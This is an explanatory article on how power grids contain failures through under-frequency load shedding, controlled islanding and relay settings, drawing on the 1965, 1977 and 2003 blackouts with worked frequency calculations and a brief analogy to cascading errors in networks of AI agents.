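# Automatic load shedding, islanding and relay standards in power grids, and their possible equivalents for AI agents

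## How a power grid stays in balance and how failures spread

An electric power grid connects generators, transmission lines and customers in one alternating-current network. Joining many power plants makes supply cheaper and steadier because other plants can cover for one that fails, but it also lets a fault in one place black out cities hundreds of miles away. Engineers limit that spread with three kinds of automatic rule. Load shedding disconnects some customers when supply runs short. Controlled separation splits the grid into islands along boundaries that engineers chose in advance or a computer calculates. Relay standards govern the settings of protective relays, the devices that trigger the disconnection of lines and generators. Some researchers now study these practices for lessons about networks of AI agents, which are programs that plan and act with little supervision and often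 depend on one another.

### Balance and frequency

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators or batteries must always supply as much power as customers are using at that moment. Operators schedule power plants hour by hour to match expected demand (load), and automatic controls adjust the output in between.

If a large plant fails, lamps and motors elsewhere keep drawing the same power. The remaining generators supply the missing energy from their own rotation, which slows them down. Conventional generators on a connected grid all turn in step, and their common speed sets the frequency of the current, which is nominally 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz), in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. A shortage of supply lowers the frequency, and a surplus raises it. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a training reference from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation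 (NERC), treats each interconnected grid as a single large machine with frequency as its speed. It also compares the grid to a set of water tanks joined by pipes, in which the level drops everywhere when people draw more than the pumps supply.

The drop in frequency takes time to spread. When a generator slows, it changes the flow of power on the lines to its neighbors, which then slow too, and the disturbance travels outward as a wave at roughly 200 to 1,000 miles per second. A sensor plugged into a wall socket in Florida can thus register the loss of a New England power plant within a few seconds. Once the swings settle, frequency is the same throughout the grid, so a device in any substation can detect a shortage without a message from a control center. The simplest automatic rules depend on this. Voltage, which operators also watch closely, is much more local and can collapse in one city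 while frequency across the grid stays close to normal.

### How fast frequency falls

The energy stored in rotating machines, called inertia, slows the fall. Engineers express it through a constant H, measured in seconds: the time for which a generator could deliver its full rated power from its stored energy alone. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, put typical power plants between 2 and 7 seconds. The initial fall then follows from one equation:

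df/dt = −(imbalance × f₀) / (2H)

Here df/dt is the rate at which the frequency f changes over time t, in hertz per second. The imbalance is load minus generation, divided by load. The nominal frequency f₀ is 60 or 50 Hz, and H is the combined inertia constant of all the running machines. The 2 appears because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a machine that loses 1 percent of its speed gives up about 2 percent of its energy. This form of the equation assumes that the total rating of the running machines roughly equals the load.

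Denholm and colleagues work through a mild case in which one of 30 generators fails. Each generator supplies 1,000 megawatts (MW) of a 30,000 MW load and has an H of about 4 seconds. After the failure, each of the other 29 has to supply an extra 34 MW from its stored energy, and frequency falls by 0.26 Hz per second. The equation gives 0.25, but the actual fall is slightly faster because the grid also loses the failed generator's inertia. Frequency would reach 59.5 Hz, the level at which load shedding begins in most of the United States, in about two seconds.

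If the imbalance is 25 percent and H is still 4 seconds, frequency falls at 0.25 × 60 / 8, or about 1.9 Hz per second. The table extends the calculation to a few other cases and to a second threshold, 57.5 Hz, near which generators' own protection starts to disconnect them.

| Imbalance | H | Initial fall | Time to 59.5 Hz | Time to 57.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 4 s | 0.25 Hz/s | 2.0 s | 10 s |
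| 10% | 4 s | 0.75 Hz/s | 0.7 s | 3.3 s |
| 25% | 4 s | 1.9 Hz/s | 0.3 s | 1.3 s |
| 25% | 2 s | 3.75 Hz/s | 0.1 s | 0.7 s |

The times assume that frequency falls at a constant rate, which is too pessimistic for the small imbalances. As frequency drops, governors (the speed controls on generators) let in more steam or water, though this takes seconds and works only on generators with spare capacity. Some motors also draw less power at lower frequency. Denholm and colleagues report that load is usually estimated to fall 1 to 2 percent for each 1 percent drop in frequency, which helps a good deal with a 3 percent shortage but hardly at all with a 25 percent one. In the larger shortage, human operators would have only about a second, which is too short to diagnose the problem and act.

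In real events, frequency has changed somewhat more slowly than the equation predicts with H at 4 seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, reports that in serious disturbances on the continent, frequency changed by 0.5 to 1 Hz per second when the imbalance was 20 percent. The equation would give 1.25 Hz per second. The observed rates imply an effective H of 5 to 10 seconds, perhaps because customers' motors add inertia and more machines were running than the load needed. At 0.5 Hz per second, frequency still drops 1 Hz in two seconds.

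Imbalances of this size rarely occur while a large grid stays connected. Continental Europe plans for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, and ENTSO-E does not consider reduced inertia critical for such a loss as long as the system remains connected. It is concerned about the grid splitting. If a region that imports a quarter of its power loses its links to the rest of the grid, it immediately has a 25 percent shortage, and only its own machines can slow the fall in frequency. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and do not inherently add inertia. But these electronics can raise output much faster than a steam valve can, so Denholm and colleagues argue that a grid with many of them may also need less inertia.

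### What relays and switches do

A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency and signals a switch, called a circuit breaker, to open when the reading crosses a setting. NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) describes how the relay detects a fault, usually a short circuit, and the breaker disconnects the affected equipment. Engineers say that the disconnected line or generator has tripped.

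The most common relay on transmission lines divides voltage by current to get the apparent impedance. A short circuit lowers voltage and raises current, so apparent impedance falls, and it falls further the closer the fault is. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains how each relay's reach is divided into three zones. Zone 1 covers about 80 percent of the line and trips with no delay. Zone 2 extends slightly past the far end and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and trips after a longer delay, as a backup in case equipment nearer the fault fails to clear it. Staggering the delays so that the relay nearest a fault acts first is called relay coordination.

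Heavy load can make a distance relay disconnect a healthy line even when there is no fault anywhere. Suppose a line takes on power from others that have tripped, so that its current doubles while voltage sags to 80 percent of normal. Apparent impedance, the ratio of voltage to current, then falls to 40 percent of its usual value. If that value lies inside zone 3 for long enough, the relay disconnects the line when the grid most needs it. The line's loadability is the current it can carry before this happens.

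Every relay setting is thus a compromise between protecting the equipment and keeping the system connected. Specialists call the first aim dependability, meaning that the relay trips for every real fault, and the second security, meaning that it never trips without one. *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009) explains that a sensitive setting catches faint faults but also trips unnecessarily, while a more cautious one may miss some faults. When lightning strikes a single line, a quick trip serves both aims, because it saves the line and losing that line briefly has little effect on the grid. *Controlling cascading failures with cooperative autonomous agents* (Hines and Talukdar, 2007) points out that the aims conflict during a cascade, when relays that protect individual lines spread the failure.

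Relay designers have mostly put protecting equipment first. PSERC (2002), a university research center for power engineering, found that relay designs favor dependability at the expense of the security of the whole system. It links this to "hidden failures", defects that usually go unnoticed until abnormal conditions expose them. Consistent with this, ORNL, the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later found in NERC's data that unnecessary trips are by far the largest category of relay misoperation. This doesn't prove a design bias, though, because the leading causes ORNL lists are wrong settings, broken relays and failed communications, and some of those are simply mistakes. There is also good reason to favor dependability, since an uncleared short circuit can wreck a transformer and destabilize nearby generators, whereas a healthy grid can normally lose one line without trouble.

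### How a cascade unfolds

Operators run grids under the N-1 criterion, which requires that the loss of any single line or generator leave all the others within their limits. After such a loss, operators must readjust the grid so that it could withstand the next one. The policy in force in 2003 allowed them up to 30 minutes to do this. A cascade typically begins when further failures occur within that time, or when nobody has noticed the first.

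Three identical lines might feed a city, each carrying 600 MW and able to carry 1,000. If one sags into a tree on a hot afternoon, its relay correctly trips it. Power on an alternating-current grid divides among the available paths according to their impedance, and operators have no valve to hold it back, so the other two lines now carry 900 MW each, which is high but within their limits. If one of them also trips, the last line must carry 1,800 MW. It overheats and sags, or its relay treats the heavy current and low voltage as a fault, and it disconnects too. Power then flows to the city along longer routes through neighboring regions, whose lines were already carrying power.

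Failures can spread slowly at first. Hines and Talukdar note that in a 1996 blackout in the western United States, the main transmission corridor was overloaded for 22 seconds before relays began to trip in rapid succession. Once enough lines have disconnected, power surges back and forth between regions, and distant relays respond to the surges as if they were short circuits. Protection systems then start to disconnect generators, because running at the wrong speed causes vibrations that can damage turbine blades, and generators are usually the most expensive machines on the system. Each disconnection worsens the power shortage for the generators still running.

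By this stage the tripped lines have cut the network into islands. Their borders lie wherever relays happened to operate, so an island may have far more load than generation, which makes its frequency fall, or far more generation than load, which makes it rise. Some islands find a balance and keep supplying power, while others lose one generator after another until they black out. The cascade stops where the surges have weakened with distance, where a dense high-voltage network can absorb them, or where so many lines have opened that none remain to carry the disturbance further. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force identified all three of these conditions in the blackout of August 2003.

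Failures that trigger further failures have an unusual distribution of sizes. According to Hines and Talukdar, the probability of large American blackouts has a power-law tail, so very large ones are rare but much more common than one would predict by extrapolating from small ones. Preventing ordinary outages is therefore not enough, and it makes sense to also work on containing failures once they begin.

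Each of the three kinds of containment rule interrupts the sequence at a different point. Relay settings act earliest, by keeping healthy lines in service under heavy flow. Related ride-through rules require generators, and sometimes large customers, to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Controlled separation splits the grid deliberately instead of letting it break up by accident, so that each island starts with generation and load nearly balanced. Load shedding is the last resort. Its main form, under-frequency load shedding (UFLS), disconnects blocks of customers in stages as frequency falls past set values, and it must finish before frequency is low enough for generators to disconnect themselves. The rules only work in combination, because a generator that trips too early can cancel the benefit of a well-designed shedding program.

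NERC drafts the reliability standards for North America. In the United States, they become binding when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them under section 215 of the Federal Power Act. FERC did this for relay loadability in *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010).

### Circuit breakers and AI agents

The term "circuit breaker" has three established meanings. On a grid, it is a switch that interrupts the current when a relay signals it to. On a stock exchange, it is a compulsory pause in trading. American exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 percent. In software, it is a pattern for programs that call other services. After a set number of failed calls, the program stops calling the failing service and returns an error immediately.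 Some time later it sends a trial request, and resumes normal calls if that succeeds. An agent circuit breaker, an automatic rule that slows or halts AI agents when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, may borrow from any of these.

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a database, and reacts to the results in a loop. When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, and this dependence is why they can be compared to a grid. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, start from the study of cascading failures in power networks and argue that an error in one agent can spread to the agents that rely on it. They add that a group may behave harmfully even if every member works as intended, because no agent has a view of the whole. Hines and Talukdar, whose "agents" were software controllers for power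 networks and long predate today's AI models, warned that a controller with incomplete information can make a choice that is right locally but wrong for the whole network. A relay, which also lacks a view of the whole, does this when it trips an undamaged but heavily loaded line. Xing and Lin's chapter sets out research problems and does not measure how often agents fail in this way, so for now the similarity is only structural. The comparison is also incomplete in a way that matters for writing rules, because all relays on a connected grid can detect a shortage from nearly the same frequency reading, and a network of agents has no obvious equivalent.

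## The 1965 blackout and the design of automatic load shedding

Automatic load shedding spread through the United States after November 9, 1965, when a blackout that began in Ontario took down most of the Northeast. The blackout started when a relay disconnected a line that was carrying slightly more power than the relay's setting allowed, although no equipment had broken and no line had shorted.

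### The failure of November 9, 1965

The line was one of five 230-kilovolt (kV) circuits that carried power north toward Toronto from the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. The Federal Power Commission (1965), the American regulator of the time, traced the failure to the line's backup relay, which was there in case the main relay or a circuit breaker failed. A breaker had stuck in 1956 and Ontario had lost Beck's entire output, so in January 1963 the provincial utility, Ontario Hydro, changed the backup relays to also detect faults beyond the next switching station. A relay with a longer reach trips at a lower load, and these would now trip at about 375 MW, well below what the lines could carry.

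The lines carried much less than that in 1963. By late 1965, breakdowns at another Ontario plant had increased imports from the United States, demand was climbing toward its winter peak, and the average flow on one line had reached 356 MW. The utility's operating staff did not know about the 375 MW setting. At 5:16:11 p.m. an ordinary fluctuation raised the flow to that level, and the relay opened the line.

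When the first line tripped, its load shifted to the other four lines, and all of them tripped in less than 2.7 seconds. About 1,500 MW that had been flowing to Toronto from the plants at Niagara reversed and surged into New York State. The Niagara generators sped up and fell out of step with the rest of the grid, and the main lines across the state opened 0.9 seconds after the last Toronto line tripped. Within four seconds of the first trip, the region had broken into four islands. Maine and part of New Hampshire kept their power.

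The island around the St. Lawrence power plant at Massena, New York, survived because its designers had planned for the loss of these lines. Five of the plant's 16 generators disconnected automatically, and the rest kept supplying nearby factories. The island around Niagara had too much generation, so its frequency rose and its steam plants shut down to protect their turbine blades. Beck's generators shut down less than 90 seconds later, which turned the surplus into a shortage. Ontario, already short of generation, split again into three parts and lost about 3,800 MW of load.

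The fourth island, which contained New York City and most of New England, was short by about 1,100 MW. Its running generators had 1,650 MW in reserve, but most of this was in steam plants, which take minutes to raise their output. Consolidated Edison (Con Edison), New York City's utility, had about 350 MW of its reserve in a single generator, which added only 110 MW before the island collapsed. As frequency fell, the plants' own pumps slowed and output fell further. By 5:28 p.m., 12 minutes after the first trip, most of southern New York and lower New England had lost power. The blackout covered 80,000 square miles and affected an estimated 30 million people. Paul Hines (2005), in an earlier paper with the same title as his article with Talukdar, put the lost load at 20,000 MW.

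Within days, Ontario Hydro raised the settings of the five relays that had triggered the blackout, according to Invention & Technology's *Learning from the Big Blackouts*. It was harder to explain why nobody had disconnected part of New York City during the 12 minutes to save the rest. Con Edison's system operator had the authority to do it, but he had no instruction specifying a frequency at which to act. A 1964 industry guide told operators to keep neighboring systems connected if at all possible, and described critically low frequency as a remote possibility in a large grid. The operator made no clear decision in time. The Federal Power Commission later thought it likely that timely shedding in some sections of the city would have averted the citywide blackout.

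### How automatic shedding spread

Relays that respond to low frequency already existed in 1965. Two of them opened lines between the American and Canadian plants at Niagara during the collapse. They separated power plants from one another but left the customers connected.

After a smaller blackout that January, some Midwestern utilities had already arranged to drop load with automatic equipment that responds to frequency. At Fort Randall, a power plant in South Dakota, maintenance work had loosened a wire in a relay circuit, and the false signal cut off the plant's generators and five 230-kV lines. This left Iowa and Nebraska short of power. Operators tried disconnecting customers by hand, but they acted too late and dropped too little load to stop the fall in frequency, and about 2 million customers lost service. After the November blackout, the Federal Power Commission only asked utilities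 to consider load shedding among other emergency measures. It left to further study whether to rely on automation or on operators with more precise instructions.

Utilities were slow to adopt automatic shedding at first. On June 5, 1967, a blackout hit about 13 million people in the mid-Atlantic states. The regulator's chairman, Lee White, testified the next day at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Mid-Atlantic Power Failure of June 5, 1967* (1967). Of the twelve utilities in the affected power pool, only Jersey Central had automatic shedding, which could drop 30 percent of its load. Two others planned to install it. Dispatchers ordered a 5 percent voltage cut to reduce demand, but it came too late. Jersey Central lost all its power along with its neighbors, probably because it shared their frequency and their shortage, and dropping 30 percent of its own load could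 not make up for the whole group's shortage. White also described an incident in southern California in which automatic shedding had matched load to the available generation and kept the system running.

General Electric published John Berdy's application guide to load shedding in 1968, and GE Vernova's *Load Shedding and Underfrequency Relays* still lists it. By 1977, utilities generally dropped 30 percent of their load in three stages of 10 percent each, at frequencies that differed by region, according to written testimony to the U.S. Congress by Charles Curtis, who then chaired the Federal Power Commission.

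Such a program might well have kept the power on in New York City in 1965. Con Edison's load was about 4,800 MW, so three stages could have removed 1,440 MW, more than the initial shortage of the whole electrical island. Frequency there also fell over minutes, which is very slow compared with the speed at which relays act.

### The New York blackout of 1977

Con Edison had automatic load shedding by July 13, 1977, but still lost its entire system that night. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *The Con Edison Power Failure of July 13 and 14, 1977* (1978) recounts how lightning struck two major lines north of the city at 8:37 p.m. and two more at 8:56. Faulty equipment kept three of the four lines out of service, and the city also lost a large generator. The remaining links to neighboring utilities made up the difference but became increasingly overloaded. By 9:30 relays had opened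 some of these links and neighboring utilities had opened the rest to protect themselves. The city's own plants could not carry the load, and the system shut down at 9:36. More than 8 million people lost power for between 5 and 25 hours.

For most of that hour, low-frequency relays had nothing to respond to, because New York was still connected to the rest of the eastern grid and shared its frequency, which a shortage in one city barely changes. The shortage overloaded lines instead, and the system operator was responsible for shedding load by hand. He did not do so promptly, despite repeated advice or directives from the dispatcher of the statewide power pool. Once the last link opened, automatic shedding was the only defense left, and it did not stop the collapse. Con Edison later conceded in its own inquiry that it had been wrong to rely on automatic shedding as a last line of defense.

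The company then decided to use a second kind of automatic shedding, which responds to overloaded links. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's staff also wanted simpler controls for manual shedding, and urged Con Edison to make every effort to make the frequency-based system effective. Curtis pointed out that the failure had stayed almost entirely within Con Edison's territory, and credited protective devices and procedures that the region had lacked in 1965.

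### Setting the stages

The first threshold of an under-frequency program should lie below the dips that a connected grid can absorb without shedding load. A large grid can lose a lot of generation with only a small dip. In January 1964 the Tennessee Valley Authority suddenly lost a plant that was producing 1,250 MW, and the Federal Power Commission noted that frequency dropped by only 0.05 Hz. A first threshold of 59.5 Hz is 0.5 Hz below normal, ten times that drop, so it mostly triggers load shedding when a region has separated from the grid.

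The lowest threshold must be safely above the frequency at which generators disconnect themselves, so all the stages have to fit into a band of perhaps 1 to 2 Hz.

Together, the stages should cover the largest shortage planners expect, which the binding American standard sets at 25 percent. Many small stages can match a given shortage more closely than a few large ones. But they trigger at frequencies closer together, so a later stage may start before an earlier one has had any effect.

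The amount of load each stage sheds is approximate, because a relay disconnects whatever load its feeder (a local distribution line) is carrying at the time. Disconnecting a feeder that serves offices sheds a lot of load on a weekday afternoon but little at night. This variation matters in a city such as New York, where commercial customers used about half of Con Edison's electricity in 1976 and demand rose and fell steeply every day. Planners can mix feeders with different daily patterns in each stage and check the stage's total load for several seasons and times of day.

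Some delay is unavoidable because a relay needs a few cycles of the current to measure frequency, and the breaker needs a few more to open. Engineers often add a deliberate pause so that a brief distortion during a short circuit does not black out a neighborhood. A longer pause makes false trips rarer, but frequency keeps falling during the pause.

Restoring customers is usually slower than shedding them and is left to operators. Frequency must first be steady near its normal value, with some generation to spare, and an island must match its neighbors' frequency and timing before it rejoins the grid. Operators then reconnect feeders in blocks small enough for the spare generation to carry. Each block may draw more power than it did before the outage, because refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners that have been off for an hour all start together. Restoring power too quickly can cause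 another outage. The Senate Committee on Commerce heard that during the 1967 blackout, one Pennsylvania utility restored power at 12:15 p.m., became unstable and lost its eastern section again.

### A worked example

Suppose a region separates from the grid with a 25 percent imbalance and an inertia constant H of 4 seconds. Its automatic load shedding has four stages, at 59.5, 59.3, 59.1 and 58.9 Hz. Each stage disconnects 7 percent of the original load 0.2 seconds after frequency falls below its threshold. The calculation ignores generator controls and the natural response of load to frequency, and measures H against the original load throughout.

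Frequency first falls at 1.875 Hz per second, by the earlier equation. It crosses 59.5 Hz after 0.27 seconds, and the first customers lose power at 0.47 seconds, when frequency has fallen to 59.13 Hz. Disconnecting them reduces the shortage to 18 percent, so the fall slows to 0.18 × 60 / 8, or 1.35 Hz per second. The other stages follow in the same way.

| Stage | Threshold crossed | Load disconnected | Frequency at that moment | Imbalance afterward | Rate of change afterward |
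|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 s | 0.47 s | 59.13 Hz | 18% short | −1.35 Hz/s |
| 2 | 0.37 s | 0.57 s | 58.98 Hz | 11% short | −0.83 Hz/s |
| 3 | 0.49 s | 0.69 s | 58.89 Hz | 4% short | −0.30 Hz/s |
| 4 | 0.67 s | 0.87 s | 58.83 Hz | 3% surplus | +0.23 Hz/s |

Frequency falls to a minimum of about 58.83 Hz less than a second after the separation. This is well above the 57.5 Hz at which generators may start to disconnect.

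The program has cut 28 percent of the load to cover a 25 percent shortage because its fixed stages of 7 percent can remove 21 or 28 percent but nothing in between. A surplus of 3 percent is harmless if the generators' governors work, because frequency takes about five seconds to climb back to 60 Hz, which gives the governors time to reduce output. A large surplus is dangerous. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding and Load Shedding Plans Reliability Standards* (2011) explains that excessive shedding can push frequency high enough for generators to disconnect. In 1965, a surplus in the island around Niagara caused generators to disconnect, which left the island short of power.

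With less inertia, the same program has much less time.

| H | Initial fall | Frequency when the first load disconnects | Lowest frequency | Margin above 57.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 1.9 Hz/s | 59.13 Hz | 58.83 Hz | 1.33 Hz |
| 2 s | 3.75 Hz/s | 58.75 Hz | 58.49 Hz | 0.99 Hz |
| 1 s | 7.5 Hz/s | 58.00 Hz | 57.74 Hz | 0.24 Hz |

At H = 1 second, frequency drops 1.5 Hz during the first stage's 0.2-second delay alone. The island survives with a margin of 0.24 Hz. Another 0.03 seconds of delay, about two cycles of the current, would use up that margin, so a slow breaker could cause the island to fail.

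Low inertia also makes over-shedding worse. The four thresholds span 0.6 Hz, so if frequency falls faster than 3 Hz per second, it crosses all of them before the first 0.2-second delay ends. The program then sheds the full 28 percent, however small the shortage. If an island is short by 15 percent and H = 4 seconds, two stages would shed 14 percent, and the natural response of load would probably cover the last 1 percent. With the same shortage at H = 1 second, all four stages operate and leave a surplus of 13 percent. Frequency then rises at 3.9 Hz per second and passes 60 Hz about 0.4 seconds later, far too soon for a steam valve to help.

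One remedy is to trigger shedding on the rate of change of frequency as well as its level. A relay that detects a steep fall can act before frequency reaches 59.5 Hz, or shed several stages of load at once. This could help a good deal in the first case above, where frequency takes 0.27 seconds to reach the first threshold and a relay might detect the slope in 0.1 seconds. At H = 1 second, it would not speed up the first stage, because frequency crosses 59.5 Hz after only 0.07 seconds.

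The slope alone also doesn't show how large the shortage is, because it depends on the imbalance divided by H. A 25 percent shortage with H at 4 seconds and a 6.25 percent shortage with H at 1 second both start at 1.875 Hz per second. A relay set for the wrong inertia will therefore cut the wrong amount of load. Short circuits and power swings also cause brief steep changes, so the relay has to measure over a longer window to rule them out, which uses up some of the time it was meant to save.

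### Acting without communication

The relays in the example do not send or receive messages. Frequency is nearly the same throughout an island, so relays a hundred miles apart respond consistently. Engineers coordinate the relays months or years earlier, when they choose the settings.

Each relay can also detect the effect of earlier load shedding by measuring frequency. When the first stage disconnects customers, frequency falls more slowly everywhere, including at a relay set at 59.1 Hz in another city. That relay operates only if the earlier stages haven't shed enough load to keep frequency above 59.1 Hz. If some earlier relays fail, later stages make up for at least part of the missing load shedding, so no single relay is essential.

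A central controller could in principle calculate exactly how much load to cut, but it would depend on communication, which can fail during a blackout. During the January 1965 blackout in the Midwest, overloaded channels kept operators from reaching one another, and in November one New England utility's microwave link failed because it ran on the power that had gone out. Hines argues that a large network is too complex to control in real time from one place, and that such control would in any case be highly vulnerable to communication problems and attack. He notes that most of the grid's automatic controllers use local information and very simple rules.

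An under-frequency relay responds only to frequency, so it could not detect New York's overloaded links in 1977. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission acknowledges that under-frequency shedding does not save an island whose voltage is collapsing.

### Who loses power

Because the relays act in a fraction of a second, someone has to choose beforehand which customers to disconnect. The choice is coarse, since opening a feeder disconnects everyone on it. The layout of the local network also limits the choice. Rochester, New York, supplied its customers through separate radial feeders in 1965, so its utility could restore hospital circuits first. New York City and Boston relied on interlinked local networks, where switching one street without its neighbors is harder.

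Planners typically exempt feeders that serve hospitals, police stations and fire stations, which shifts the burden to other customers. If a program must be able to shed 28 percent of the load and 30 percent of the load is exempt, it has to include 40 percent of the rest. This is a reason to keep the list of exemptions short and ask essential services to arrange their own backup supply. The Federal Power Commission wanted hospitals, airports, tunnels and basic communications to do so.

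Utilities can spread the burden of outages by rotating them among customers. When a heat wave left St. Louis short of power in 1966, the local utility disconnected groups of customers more or less in turn. This works when a shortage lasts for hours. Automatic shedding happens too quickly for customers to take turns during an event, so a utility can only rotate the assignments between events, for example by moving feeders from the first stage to the last each year. Otherwise the same neighborhoods always lose power first, because the fourth stage is shed only after the other three.

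Some customers agree to have their power cut during shortages in return for compensation. When a Florida utility lost about half of its generation in January 1965, it cut off only one customer, an industrial one with an interruptible contract. These contracts suit factories that can stop safely, but Con Edison had no large industrial customers in 1965.

Utilities face the same question among themselves. The 1964 industry guide made each system responsible for relieving its own shortage. But a frequency relay cannot detect which utility is short, so it disconnects customers of a well-supplied utility as readily as those of the utility that caused the problem. Jersey Central's customers were exposed to this in 1967 because their utility was the only one in its pool with automatic shedding. If every utility in a region connects the same share of its load to these relays, each gives up about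 as much as its neighbors do, and none gains by leaving the relays out.

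## The August 2003 blackout and the relay rules that followed

On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut off about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Utilities across the region already had automatic load shedding, which disconnected roughly 25,000 MW of customer load that afternoon. This kept the power on in some places, but the region still lost 61,800 MW of load. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that backup relays had greatly accelerated the collapse by disconnecting lines that had no fault on them. A backup relay had started the 1965 blackout in the same way. This time, the blackout led to binding standards for relay settings, which NERC and FERC are still extending.

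### How the collapse spread from Ohio

Alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron, stopped working at 2:14 p.m. The operators did not begin to suspect this for more than 90 minutes, according to NERC's final report of July 2004, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*. Starting at 3:05, three 345-kV lines sagged into overgrown trees within 45 minutes, and their relays correctly tripped them. The power moved to smaller 138-kV lines, 16 of which eventually failed. Those failures cut off about 600 MW of customer load around Akron, but this did not relieve the remaining large lines enough.

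At 4:05:57 the Sammis-Star line tripped, cutting the last 345-kV path into northern Ohio from the southeast. The current was above the line's emergency rating and the voltage was low, so the apparent impedance fell inside zone 3, the long-reaching backup zone of the line's distance relay. There was no short circuit, and the line had not touched a tree. Much of the extra current was reactive, which sustains the magnetic fields of motors and transformers but delivers no useful energy. The line's reactive flow was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day. A distance relay also responds to reactive current, which brings its reading closer to that of a short circuit.

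Thirteen more major lines tripped on long-reaching relays in the next five minutes, one of them with voltage at 80 percent of normal. Zone 3 relays normally wait one or two seconds before tripping, but several of the Michigan relays were zone 2 relays that their owner had set to serve as zone 3. They overreached their lines by more than 200 percent and had no deliberate delay. All these relays operated according to their settings, so better maintenance would not have prevented the trips.

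The Task Force thought that without these trips, each overloaded line might have stayed in service for 20 to 30 minutes before it sagged into something; one line in Ohio had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 percent of its rating. The grid was still settling after each loss, so operators might have had between 15 minutes and an hour to recognize the problem and shed load. NERC judged that after Sammis-Star the cascade would have been difficult or impossible to stop with the protection and controls then installed. The two findings are compatible, because the long-reaching relays were part of that protection. But the extra time would have helped only if someone had acted, and FirstEnergy's operators had already missed most of an hour of line failures.

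Automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage would not have depended on the operators, but the area around Cleveland and Akron had no equipment for it. The Task Force thought that cutting 1,500 MW there before the Sammis-Star line tripped might have prevented the blackout. Under-frequency relays were no use while Ohio was still connected to the eastern grid, as had been the case in New York City in 1977.

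By 4:10:39, Detroit, Toledo and Cleveland had lost their strong links to the west and south. The power they needed now flowed the other way around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 350 MW to 3,700 MW in less than a second, and reversed about a second later. Relays tripped two very long lines between Pennsylvania and New York in zone 1, which has no delay. A longer line has a higher impedance, so its zone 1 covers a wider range of readings and a surge is more likely to fall within it.

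By 4:10:45 the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. The separation left the regions to the south and west with a surplus of about 3,700 MW and a frequency of 60.3 Hz, which they could easily handle. Trips without a fault had spread the blackout across Ohio and Michigan, but similar trips kept it out of most of Pennsylvania, which complicates the case for preventing them.

### What happened to each island

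The separated Northeast had been importing power, so it had too little generation from the start. It broke up further within seconds, mostly along long or heavily loaded lines. The investigators concluded that deliberate separation could not have protected any region that day.

| Island | Balance when it formed | Automatic load shedding | Frequency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England and the Maritime Provinces | Nearly balanced, with a small surplus | 1,098 MW in New England | Small swings | Mostly kept power |
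| Western New York, with two Ontario hydro stations | Surplus | About 3,500 MW (the state's total less the eastern share) | Rose to 63.4 Hz | Stabilized with about half its load |
| Eastern New York, northern New Jersey, southwestern Connecticut | Short | 7,115 MW in New York | Fell below 58 Hz | Collapsed, except around Albany |
| Most of Ontario | Very short | About 3,000 MW, then 4,800 MW | Fell to 56 Hz | Collapsed, losing 22,500 MW of load |
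| Cleveland | Very short | About 1,750 MW | Fell rapidly | Collapsed |

New England had been exporting nearly 600 MW to New York, so losing the connection left it with slightly too much generation. It still needed help from operators because voltage rose too high at first and then sagged as factories and other large customers came back on. By 4:16 operators had started every fast generator they had, and by 4:40 they had disconnected about 500 MW of load by hand.

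Western New York had too much generation, the opposite of its neighbors' problem. Nine lines opened inside Ontario, which left the large Beck and Saunders hydro stations connected to New York while load shedding was disconnecting customers there. Frequency rose to 63.4 Hz, and the nuclear units in the island tripped. The island settled at about 5,700 MW of load, supported by hydro plants at Niagara and on the St. Lawrence, and operators later used it to restart both New York and Ontario. The island nearly failed from over-shedding, the same danger as in the low-inertia example above but on a much larger scale.

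Eastern New York shed more load than planners had thought necessary. NERC required regions to be able to shed at least 25 to 30 percent, and Con Edison shed over 40 percent. The Task Force gave several reasons why this did not balance load and generation. Power plants were disconnecting at the same time as customers, so the shortage kept growing. Voltage was also changing so fast that the relays removed less load than expected. The region was oscillating, so even a perfect match between load and generation at one moment might not have lasted. The Task Force thought the island might have reached a balance if it had separated more slowly and kept more generators running.

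Ontario shed 12 percent of its remaining load when frequency fell below 59.3 Hz and another 19 percent near 58.8 Hz. But the lines that opened near Niagara and the St. Lawrence had cut the province off from about 2,300 MW of generation at Beck and Saunders, and it was still sending 2,500 MW to Michigan and Ohio. Together, the two equaled the roughly 4,800 MW that the second stage shed. The last lines to Michigan tripped at 4:11:57, when frequency had already fallen to 56 Hz, and the province went dark a second later.

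In Cleveland, the generators disconnected before load shedding had finished. Relays shed about 1,300 MW of load, the remaining power plants tripped on low frequency, and relays then shed another 434 MW, too late to save much of the system.

### Generators that disconnected too early

More than 508 generators at 265 power plants shut down during the blackout. Only 29 tripped before Ohio separated from Pennsylvania at 4:10:38.6. Another 50 tripped in the next seven seconds, as the Northeast split off. The remaining 431 tripped after the islands had formed, many of them during load shedding.

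Some of these generators were in danger, but the Task Force found others whose owners had set their protection far too cautiously. Some under-voltage relays tripped at 90 percent of normal voltage or higher, although a motor does not stall until voltage falls to about 70 percent. The investigators saw no reason for a setting above 80 percent.

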